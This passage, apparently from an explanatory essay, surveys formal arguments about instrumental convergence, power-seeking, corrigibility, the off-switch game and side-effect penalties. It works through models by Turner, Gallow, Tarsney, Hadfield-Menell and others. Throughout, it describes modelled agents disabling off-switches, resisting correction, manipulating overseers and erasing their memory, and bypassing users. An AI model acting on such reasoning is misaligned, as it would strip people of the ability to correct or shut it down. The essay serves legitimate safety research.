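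Another approach is to define goals in terms of the features of the world that a trained network represents. Turner and Tadepalli did this when they attached rewards to keys and swords instead of screens. This can make the argument for avoiding shutdown depend less on how states are counted. Suppose a robot's goal depends only on how many cans it collects, and it can collect any number from zero to ten if it stays on but none if it is switched off. It should stay on if it wants more cans, and it does equally well either way if it wants fewer. No goal of this kind strictly favours shutdown, however many copies of the "off" state we include.

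This argument works because everything the robot cares about is at least as easy to achieve when it is on. It fails if the robot also cares about saving electricity or obeying an instruction to switch off. A designer would probably want the robot to care about obeying that instruction, so whether the argument applies to a real system depends on which features its training has taught it to value.

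*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes an argument about training that doesn't involve counting goals. It supposes that advanced systems acquire broad goals that conflict with what people want. A system with such goals has a reason to behave well when it thinks supervisors would notice and penalise bad behaviour. Behaving well earns it high rewards, which reinforce the goals that led it to do so. If this is right, training could make power-seeking goals common even if they were a small minority of all possible goals. But the argument needs evidence that systems acquire such goals and understand their situation well enough to act on them strategically.

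Turner has also come to think that a prediction needs this kind of premise. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he rejects the view that instrumental convergence is simply a fact about the space of possible plans. He argues that we can't predict that an AI will do harm without taking a position on how it will tend to select its plans. He doesn't claim that advanced AI will be safe.

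*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the thesis that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but argues that there are limits to how well this predicts what artificial agents will do. It argues that such predictions are more reliable when agents have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. The amount of power might matter because a small gain in options may not be worth a detour, as in the example where the move with more POWER was best for only a third of goals. Near-absolute power could help with almost anything an agent wanted to change about the world. Even then, whether the agent would take the opportunity depends on how much it cares about the way it gets that power.

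## What happens to power-seeking when outcomes record the act itself?

Adding a log of past actions to Turner's example reduced the share of goals that favour going right from 75% to 50%. Turner also examined this effect in a more general setting by comparing three kinds of goal in one environment. The first kind assigns utilities to observation histories, which are complete sequences of what the agent observes. The second assigns them to action-observation histories, which also include everything the agent does, and the third assigns ordinary rewards to states.

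For example, an agent first chooses "live" or "die", and then presses either 0 or 1, twice. If it is alive, its screen shows each number it presses. If it is dead, the screen stays blank. (Turner treats death as the loss of all influence over later observations, so a dead agent can still act.) Suppose the utilities of the items in a row of the table are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each item in that row is then equally likely to be the best, and the agent makes whichever first choice leads to the best one.

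| What has a utility | Possibilities after "live" | Possibilities after "die" | Share of goals favouring "live" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation history | 00, 01, 10, 11 | blank twice | 4/5 |
| Final observation | 0, 1 | blank | 2/3 |
| Action-observation history | 00, 01, 10, 11, each pressed and seen | 00, 01, 10, 11, each pressed but not seen | 4/8 = 1/2 |

The final observation stands in for state-based rewards here, because the average reward that an agent maximises over an unlimited future depends only on where it ends up. With ten presses instead of two, there are 1,024 observation histories after "live" and still only one after "die", so the top share rises to about 99.9%. The other two shares stay the same.

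Turner concluded that instrumental convergence is strong for utility functions over observation histories, moderate for state-based rewards, and absent for utility functions over action-observation histories. In the last case, the best behaviour tends to look like the twitching of Shah's robot. Turner also suggested that a powerful agent with a random utility function over observation histories might be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function.

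The figure of 1/2 depends on letting the agent keep pressing buttons after it dies. If death ends the record, there is one history after "die" and four after "live", so the share returns to 4/5, even though the histories still record every act. A chess experiment that a commenter described to Turner illustrates the same effect. The experimenters had a chess program assign random values to positions and play against itself at different search depths. A branch with more positions is more likely to contain the highest random value, so the deeper searches favoured moves that left more legal moves later, and they won consistently.

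### Gallow's grand-world decisions

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow tests Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis using outcomes that record acts. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we don't know, and asks what we could still predict about its choices.

Gallow distinguishes the claim that resources or power would be useful to most agents who had them from the claim that most agents will pursue them. Bostrom's thesis combines the two. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad likewise says money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A model whose outcomes record only how much money an agent ends up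 with can't represent this objection to robbery.

Gallow calls a decision "small-world" if some outcome could follow from two different acts, and "grand-world" if none could. He admits to slightly abusing Savage's terms. Savage's omelette table is a small world by Savage's own standard, since it leaves out almost everything in the cook's life. But the cook's decision is grand-world by Gallow's definition, because the table's six outcomes are all different and each could follow from only one act.

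Gallow uses grand-world decisions because real agents face them. Suppose Sia mostly wants to calculate digits of π, and could take a break to turn humanity's atoms to some other use. Gallow argues that we shouldn't assume away the possibility that Sia would rather keep calculating. This is a good reason to let outcomes record acts, but it leaves open how much agents care about the acts recorded.

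### Five propositions about random desires

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a number for each possible outcome. If nobody designs those desires, he argues, we should treat them as a random sample that meets three conditions:

- Every outcome has the same expected utility, μ.
- Each outcome's utility is as likely to be x above μ as x below it.
- The utilities are independent, so learning how much Sia likes some outcomes tells us nothing about the rest.

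(His proofs also need a technical condition that rules out ties.)

Proposition 1 is that if acts A and B have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour A over B, and infinitely many favour B over A. To find desires that favour A, we pick a set of outcomes that A makes more likely than B does, and give those outcomes a higher utility than all the others.

Proposition 2 is that in any grand-world decision, infinitely many desires make any one act better than *every* alternative. We only have to give a higher utility to the outcomes in which Sia performs that act. This can fail in a small-world decision. Suppose that for each outcome there is an act that is certain to produce it, and that one further act might produce any of them. The uncertain act's expected utility is an average, so it can't exceed the utility of the best outcome, which another act is certain to produce.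 If outcomes record acts, Sia could still prefer the uncertain act because Sia enjoys not knowing what will happen.

By Proposition 3, if Sia's desires are random in Gallow's sense, they are just as likely to favour A over B as B over A. The difference between the two expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent utilities, each symmetric around μ, and the weights add up to zero, so the difference is symmetric around zero. The result holds in both small-world and grand-world decisions.

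Acts that are equally likely to win every paired comparison may still have different chances of being best overall. For proposition 4, Gallow adds the assumption that the utilities follow normal distributions with the same mean and spread. He then measures how little an act A leaves to chance by

‖P_A‖ = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes. An act with a certain outcome scores 1, and a coin toss between two outcomes scores about 0.71. Proposition 4 is that in a grand-world decision, an act is more likely to be best the higher its score. Averaging over several outcomes pulls an act's expected utility towards the middle, while a certain outcome is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad. If Sia has one certain act and two coin tosses to choose from, the certain act is best with a probability of about 37%, and each coin toss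 with a probability of about 32%.

Proposition 5 gives a lower limit. In a grand-world decision with n acts, the probability that Sia chooses any particular one is at least

1/2ⁿ⁻¹

By proposition 3, an act has a 1/2 probability of beating any given one of its n − 1 rivals. Learning that it has beaten one rival is, if anything, evidence that its expected utility is high, so this can't reduce its chance of beating the others. Its probability of beating all of them is therefore at least (1/2)^(n − 1), which is 25% with three acts and 12.5% with four.

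These lower limits depend on how we divide up the acts. Suppose Sia can garden, dance or exterminate humanity. The probability that Sia chooses any given act is at least 25%, and it is exactly 1/3 if each act's outcome is certain and the three utilities have the same distribution. If we divide dancing into nine dances, making eleven acts, the lower limit for extermination falls below 0.1%, and the exact probability under the same assumptions falls to 1/11.

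### Three biases

Gallow finds three ways in which random desires would still make some choices more likely than others. One is a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, which follows from proposition 4. He sees no reason to think that this bias favours the means on Bostrom's list, since the results of new technology or greater intelligence are hard to predict. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the results of a plan to eliminate them might not be, because they would depend on how humans responded.

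The bias is also small. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to pick either.

The second bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose Sia will choose between prizes *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose *a*. If only the prizes matter to it, changing is never better than keeping its present desires. If outcomes also record whether Sia changed, it compares "changed and got *a*" with the better of "kept and got *a*" and "kept and got *b*". When all these utilities have the same distribution, keeping is better with probability 2/3, so recording the act weakens the bias but doesn't remove it.

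*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* rejects the idea that rational agents tend to preserve their goals, arguing that abandoning a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take a required means to any goal it has. But Gallow's calculation needs to assume only that Sia compares the two options using the desires it has when it chooses, so it doesn't need to show that changing goals is a failure of that kind.

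The third bias is towards having more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and the game ends when it takes one. Only one of its five plans takes the first prize, so if the five utilities are independent and have the same distribution, Sia waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

In this case, it makes no difference whether Sia is a resolute agent, which adopts a plan and sticks to it, or a sophisticated one, which predicts its own later choices. The two kinds of agent can differ in general, but Gallow finds that both are biased towards having more choices.

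This is not a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the first round, it gets the same choice once more, so it has three plans: never play, play once or play twice. A resolute Sia that was equally likely to adopt any of these would play the first round with probability 2/3. The bias against chance lowers this slightly, to about 64% if utilities are normally distributed.

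Gallow concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. Eliminating humans might even reduce the number of choices Sia faces later, because other agents force decisions on it.

### Plans and first steps

Gallow posted *Instrumental Convergence? [Draft]* in 2023, and one reader objected that its main result was about the wrong question. The reader imagined an agent that makes a million small edits to a world described by 1,000 numbers, and that can spend a step improving its technology to make later edits larger. By proposition 3, if we compare one plan that starts by improving technology with one that doesn't, random desires are equally likely to favour either. But nearly all the best plans might still start by improving technology.

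A smaller example shows that both claims can be true. Suppose an agent that cares only about which prize it gets faces a draw for one of three prizes, each with probability 1/3. It can leave the draw alone or get a tool that raises the probability of one prize of its choice to 0.4 and lowers that of each of the other two to 0.3. By proposition 3, using the tool to favour the first prize is better than leaving the draw alone for half of all random desires, and the same is true for each of the other prizes. Yet every agent that isn't indifferent between the prizes should get the tool, because it can favour the prize it likes best.

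Gallow replied that two of his biases compete in the reader's example. More plans may start by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which effect would be larger. The reader answered that making the environment predictable and keeping the number of actions the same would remove both effects. Each edit would change a number by 0.01 at first and by 0.1 after the improvement.

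Whether better technology still has an advantage then depends on Gallow's third condition. If every complete history has an independent utility, and the two first steps lead to equally many histories, neither step has an advantage. But if the agent wants some of the numbers to be as high or as low as possible, larger edits help. Other readers objected to the condition itself because they expected agents to value similar worlds similarly. The reader's objection seems right about what we should compare, but it shows that technology is useful only if agents do value similar worlds similarly.

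### Tarsney's four kinds of power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, compares everything an agent could do from one position in a decision tree with everything it could do from another. The agent can bring about different lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) by following different strategies. Outcomes need not record the acts that led to them, so the same lottery may be available from two positions.

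Tarsney's random agents maximise expected utility. Their utility functions are drawn from a distribution in which swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves a utility function equally likely, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and an agent has zero probability of being indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or symmetric around their mean.

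He then defines four ways position X can give an agent more power than position Y, and proves how a random agent would choose between the two positions.

| Relation | X gives more power than Y if | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others | more often than Y, but not always |
| Interiority | X offers every lottery that Y does, and every small change to each of them | with probability 1 |
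| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after we relabel the outcomes of Y's lotteries | at least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after we relabel the outcomes of Y's lotteries | more often than Y, but not always |

The tool in the prize draw gives the agent more power in the sense of interiority. With it, the agent can shift a little probability from any prize to any other, so it can improve on the original draw unless it is indifferent between all the prizes.

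Permuted inclusion guarantees less because the extra lotteries may be useless to the agents that would otherwise choose Y. In Tarsney's example, Y gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while X offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns Y's lottery into the first of X's. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses Y, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses X, so each position is equally likely to be chosen.

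Gallow warned that "power is useful" becomes a tautology if power means the ability to pursue one's goals without any downside. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are simple, but points out that they imply a willingness to take risks for power. Suppose an agent in the prize draw gives one prize a utility of 1 and the others 0. The draw is worth 1/3 to it without the tool and 0.4 with it. To get the tool, it would accept up to a 1/6 chance of ending up with nothing, since 5/6 × 0.4 = 1/3.

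Tarsney also uses these relations to support the more familiar claim that survival is at least as good as death for every goal. A dead agent has only one lottery, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. But this argument fails if outcomes record acts, because "died" and "survived but did nothing" are then different outcomes, and an agent might prefer the first. More generally, only permuted inclusion can still hold between the positions that two acts in a grand-world decision lead to. Inclusion and interiority can't hold because the two acts never offer the same lottery, and permuted interiority can't hold because no strategy available after one act gives any probability to the outcomes of the other.

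Even when outcomes don't record the act, most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely rank them. Tarsney therefore asks whether a better definition could rank every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts what random agents prefer, and he proves that none can.

In the four-outcome case of his proof, position X lets the agent eliminate one outcome and gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. Position Y lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and gives the others 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the rest 1, while an agent that is hard to please gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

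| Agent | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Complete ignorance about which outcomes an agent likes leaves open whether it is easy or hard to please. If nearly all random agents are easy to please, they choose X, and if nearly all are hard to please, they choose Y. Any ranking of the two positions would therefore give the wrong prediction for one of these groups. If the four utilities are independent and share a distribution that is symmetric around its mean, as Gallow's conditions allow, X and Y are equally likely to be better. So assumptions about the distribution of goals can change the prediction even when everyone agrees on the outcomes.

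### Near-absolute power

The difficulty matters less for an agent that might gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available probabilities have only a small effect on expected utility.

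Whether an agent would try to gain such power depends on its alternatives. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 0.99, a failed attempt 0, and not trying 0.3. The agent should try if its chance of success is above about 30%. If not trying is worth 0.95, the chance has to be above about 96%. Tarsney expects his results to predict less in a world of many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet private one.

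He also notes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough. For example, if outcomes record acts, an agent that has seized power can't bring about an outcome in which it never seized power. Even near-absolute power won't help the agent if that is the outcome it wants most.

Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at other agents' expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents disagree and won't defer to each other, one agent's power is likely to limit another's, but his theorems don't show when this happens.

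### Why the results differ

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney all start by assuming we don't know an agent's goals. Part of their disagreement is about outcomes, and we can measure its effect in the prize draw. The table shows how likely an agent is to get the tool if every outcome has an independent, normally distributed utility. The last column gives the same probability for a broken tool that has the same three settings but doesn't change the draw.

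| What outcomes record | Working tool | Broken tool |
|---|---|---|
| The prize | 100% | indifferent |
| The prize and whether the agent got the tool | about 54% | 50% |
| The prize and every act, including the setting | about 75% | 75% |

In the top row, the same prizes are available with and without the tool, so only the tool's effect matters. In the middle row, "first prize with the tool" and "first prize without it" have unrelated utilities, and the difference between them usually outweighs the small improvement in the odds. In the bottom row, there are three ways to use the tool and one way to leave it, so the agent gets the tool about three times in four. The figure is almost the same for the broken tool, so it reflects Gallow's bias towards more choices and depends very little on whether the tool is useful.

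Recording acts therefore doesn't always make power-seeking less likely. Turner's 1/2 and Gallow's 4/5 both come from outcomes that record every act, but they differ because Turner's dead agent can keep pressing buttons, while Gallow's game ends when Sia takes a prize. Proposition 3 doesn't depend on recording acts. It gives even odds because it compares two complete plans, whereas Turner's shares concern the first step.

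The other part of the disagreement is about goals. Gallow's independence condition has a much stronger effect when outcomes record acts, because it makes an agent's attitude to a prize depend entirely on how it got the prize. A less extreme agent would care mainly about the prize and somewhat about the act. For example, the tool is worth about 0.067 to the agent that gives one prize a utility of 1 and the others 0. If that agent also likes or dislikes having the tool, by an amount equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, it gets the tool with probability 5/6.

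Tarsney expects something similar. He accepts that if agents can have preferences about their own actions, no kind of power will attract all of them, since some might strongly dislike seeking it. But if we know nothing about their preferences, they seem no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so they might still choose power more often than not. He leaves a full treatment for later work. The example supports him as long as the act's appeal is independent of what the agent could do with the power, but it wouldn't apply to agents whose developers had trained them to avoid seeking power.

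Gallow's results are not very reassuring either. In a choice between two acts, proposition 3 gives each a probability of 1/2, and Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". But Gallow doesn't claim that real systems will have random desires. When readers criticised his distribution, he replied that he had chosen the most natural one he could find, and asked what defenders of the thesis would use instead. One reader answered that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that actual training produces. If developers reward a robot only for the number of cans it delivers, it may learn to value equal deliveries equally, however it got the cans. If they also penalise it for taking cans from other robots, it may learn to treat theft as part of the outcome.

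## Are other conclusions about AI safety as sensitive to the model?

Formal results about corrigibility, and about how to keep agents from doing unwanted damage, also depend on how the modeller describes states, acts and outcomes. AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change its policy, and doesn't manipulate them. Designers may want an agent to treat disabling an off-switch, like theft, as part of the outcome.

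### Accepting correction

Turner's essay *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* asks whether an agent can maximise expected utility, have a goal worth pursuing, and still accept whatever correction people choose. (VNM stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who introduced the axiomatic theory of expected utility.)

We can picture the essay's example as a building with rooms A, B and C. The agent starts in B and gets its reward after ten steps. By default, people correct it after its first move, and it must then go to a room they have chosen. If it uses its first move to disable the off-switch, nobody can correct it and it can end up in any room.

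Suppose only the final room matters, and A is worth 3, B 2 and C 1. If people choose C, the agent gets 1 by complying and 3 by disabling the switch. If they choose A, it gets 3 either way, so it has no reason to leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch never lowers this agent's reward, because it can still reach every room. Compliance can be optimal for all three corrections only if the rooms have equal rewards, and then the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

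The table compares this utility function with two that record more.

| Utility depends on | People send it to C | It disables the switch and goes to A | People leave it alone and it goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final room | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The final room, plus 10 if people corrected the agent | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| The final room, but 0 if the agent ever disabled the switch | 1 | 0 | 3 |

With the bonus of 10, the agent complies with any correction. But Turner points out that such an agent wants correction for its own sake. If people weren't going to correct it, it would gain by manipulating them into doing so.

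The function in the bottom row comes from a comment on the essay:

U(history) = 0 if the agent disabled the switch, and R(final room) otherwise

where R is always positive. This agent never disables the switch, has no general wish for correction, and still prefers A when it is free to choose. The inconsistency disappears because the outcome now includes an act. One critic concluded that Turner's proof applies only to utility functions over final states. On this critic's view, corrigibility is a preference about the methods an agent uses, so we shouldn't expect to express it by ranking the places where the agent ends up.

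Turner called penalties of this kind a "hacky prohibition", because they just rule out the bad act. A designer would have to recognise every way of disabling a switch, including ways nobody has thought of yet. The function also gives the agent a reason to manipulate people. If they plan to send it to C, it gets 3 instead of 1 by tricking them into choosing A.

Another proposal in the comments was to compensate the agent for what it loses. If people send it to C, it gets an extra 2, so correction and freedom are both worth 3 and it has no reason to seek or avoid correction. But suppose people are about to change their minds anyway, and the agent could manipulate them into doing so a moment earlier and erase their memory of the manipulation. The result would be the same, so an indifferent agent might do it.

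Another objection is that we can't tell from a record of what happened whether people were in control. People control an agent if it would have done something else had they given a different instruction. Two agents might both go to C when told to, though only one would have gone to A if told to. Their histories are the same, so a utility function over histories gives them the same score.

Turner's negative result therefore holds for any rewards we give the rooms, and adding rooms only makes it less likely that people will choose the room the agent likes best. The result fails once outcomes can include whether the agent disabled the switch. Manipulation remains a problem whether or not outcomes include this.

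### The off-switch game

Some readers of Turner's essay thought that accepting correction makes sense only for an agent that is unsure what its goal should be. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) had already studied such an agent in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a robot wants to maximise a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what she values. It can carry out a plan at once, bypassing its off-switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also propose the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The plan has utility U for both of them, and switching off has utility 0.

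| Robot's choice | If the human would allow the plan | If the human would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | U | 0 |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the human knows which it is and chooses rationally, the expected utilities are:

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Switch itself off: 0

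Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 4, because the human blocks the plan exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a human, waiting is never worse, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, whatever the exact probabilities.

The result does depend on modelling the human as someone who chooses. If she were part of the environment and pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 2 = 1, less than acting at once, so the robot should act at once.

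Human error has a similar effect. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should act at once if e is above 0.4. A robot that is 95% sure its plan is good should act at once if e is above 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But a wrongly confident robot would reason the same way about an adult. Giving the robot more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes it defer more but also less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

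*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a game in which one player's move can reveal something to the other, and models the human as having limited rationality. It objects to earlier work that modelled an irrational human as someone who minimises utility.

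*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes the acts by attaching a shutdown instruction to each one. The robot learns both which acts the human prefers and whether she wants it to shut down, and it can block a shutdown or cause one. The model can therefore include the requirement that the robot do neither, which the original game's three choices can't fully express.

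### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI assistant has code that would delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

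| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The whole arrangement is then worth 1. It is better for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. The user can then infer that any question is about modern code, so she should still agree only on version 2.0. This is worth

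(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75

So an assistant that shares the user's goals should sometimes bypass her, even though she is perfectly rational.

If the user could also see the type of code, or if the assistant could first tell her "legacy" or "modern", the assistant could always ask, and the value would rise to 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal when the assistant's observations reveal nothing about the state beyond what the human's observations reveal, even if the human doesn't know the full state.

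The assistant can ask less often as the human learns more, though one might expect the opposite. In another version of the example, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B.

| User's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask, and she should agree only on version 2.0. This policy is worth 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she should refuse only on version 1.0. This policy is worth about 1.33. With this finer view of the states, both sides do better and the assistant defers less. Garber and colleagues also construct cases with a limited message channel in which allowing the assistant one more message changes it from always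 waiting to almost never waiting.

In these examples, bypassing the user raises a payoff that she shares, so it isn't harmful. Garber and colleagues worry that a payoff function may leave out some of what people value, in which case it could matter that she had no chance to refuse. They assume that asking her doesn't lower the payoff.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost of asking. A warehouse robot's sensors show that a shelf will collapse if it grabs an item, but its operator can't see this. She values the grab at 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. Her expected utility is

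0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49

She would therefore approve the grab if the robot asked, unless she learned something from being asked. If she learns nothing, asking lowers the payoff by 100 and achieves nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. If both understand that the robot asks only about dangerous grabs, she will stop it. Even if the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that she has these values, asking about a dangerous grab is worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320. The value of asking therefore depends on whether the model includes what she can infer from being asked.

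*The Oversight Game* (2025) changes the question by removing the uncertainty about preferences and studying when to use a limited supply of human oversight.

The original result about deferring still holds when the probabilities change, and even when the human is poorly informed, provided the robot knows nothing relevant that she doesn't. It can fail if the robot does have such knowledge, if asking her lowers the payoff, or if she makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot with another way to learn what she wants might disable its off switch, learn it that way, and then decide for itself.

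### Penalties for side effects

A designer who can't list everything an agent shouldn't damage can instead penalise it for changing the world. The agent's reward at each step becomes

task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure deviation by how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states, averaged over all states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

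penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the best value the agent can achieve for goal i after the given action in state s.

One of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds contains a conveyor belt carrying a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and should then leave it alone. Suppose we distinguish three states, in which the vase is on the belt, off it and intact, or broken. The agent can bring about any of the three while the vase is whole, but only the broken state is possible after it breaks.

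One possible baseline is the world in which the agent never acted and the vase breaks. If the penalty counts gains in reachability as well as losses, the agent receives a penalty of 2/3 at every step after it rescues the vase, because it can reach two more of the three states than it could in the baseline. It can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, and in the experiments agents with this penalty did so after collecting their reward.

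The stepwise baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing *at that step*. The agent is penalized once for the rescue and would be penalized again for putting the vase back, so it leaves the vase safe. The comparison has to include later steps, because the vase doesn't break immediately. Every penalty that used this baseline did well in the vase world.

Comparing the world with its starting state also works here but fails in another gridworld, where the belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents using either measure took it off the belt.

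### Which states count?

The penalty also depends on which states the description treats as distinct. The table gives the penalty for putting the rescued vase back so that it breaks, compared with leaving it safe. We ignore the delay and the agent's own position. For attainable utility, we give each state an independent random reward between 0 and 1 and assume the agent cares about the distant future. If the agent can reach n states, the best of them is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The figures are differences between these averages, before any rescaling.

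| Description | States in reach, vase whole | States in reach, vase broken | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the vase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On the belt, safe or broken | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Adds a lamp the agent can always switch | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Separates 97 safe places for the vase | 99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Separates 97 ways to arrange the pieces | 99 | 97 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

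The lamp does not affect relative reachability and only slightly affects attainable utility, because the agent can use it whether or not the vase is broken. But if the description distinguishes many arrangements of the broken pieces, and the agent can choose among them, the penalty for breaking the vase is almost zero. As in Thorstad's Dreamland, the agent then has many options that nobody cares about.

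Designers can reduce this problem by deciding what matters. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps using human feedback. With attainable utility, designers can choose the other goals instead of drawing them at random. If the only other goal is to keep the vase whole, the penalty is the same in every row except the top, no matter how many arrangements of the pieces we distinguish.

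Random goals can still work well. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough to stop an agent from pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. On the podcast AXRP, Turner said that later work in larger environments needed only one. But these tests used state descriptions without thousands of pointless options, so they don't show that the penalty would work with every description.

### What counts as doing nothing?

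The stepwise baseline needs an action that counts as doing nothing, and sometimes that action is dangerous. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent is driving on a winding road. If it did nothing, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. On AXRP, interviewer Daniel Filan described an agent that opens a door to leave a house. If it does nothing next, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, but that counts as a change from the baseline, so the agent has a reason to leave the door open.

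Turner agreed that the baseline doesn't distinguish between the wind and people reacting to the agent's actions. He also noted that in some environments the agent has no way to do nothing, because every move closes off some options. He suggested that in small gridworlds the default could be whatever keeps the most goals achievable. But in the sushi restaurant, that default would take away the diner's meal, and in the real world it could mean accumulating resources.

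*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps a chosen baseline action but adjusts the penalty weight as the agent operates, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This helps with choosing β, but someone still has to choose the baseline and define which outcomes are undesirable.

The baseline also affects whether the agent accepts shutdown. In one of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, people will switch the agent off after two steps unless it disables the switch. If the penalty counts only losses of ability, it is zero for disabling the switch, because an agent that stays on can do more. Attainable utility preservation also penalises gains, but the size of the penalty depends on how long the comparison with doing nothing lasts. If it lasts only one step, the agent could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now changes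 its ability very little. For a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, the penalty is 1. If the comparison continues until shutdown, the penalty is about 250 with the discount factor they used, 0.996. The agents with the longer comparison left the switch alone.

This penalty avoids part of the difficulty in the three-room example because it isn't a fixed ranking of final rooms. It penalises the agent for escaping whichever correction people would make by default, whether that sends the agent to A or to C. Turner warns that this works only in a narrow range of situations, where the agent would soon be shut down if it did nothing.

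Agents can behave differently even with the same baseline. With the starting state as the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the off-switch alone, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it in the same gridworld. The two teams computed the penalty differently, and Turner and colleagues' agent planned nine steps ahead, while Krakovna and colleagues' agents learned by trial and error.
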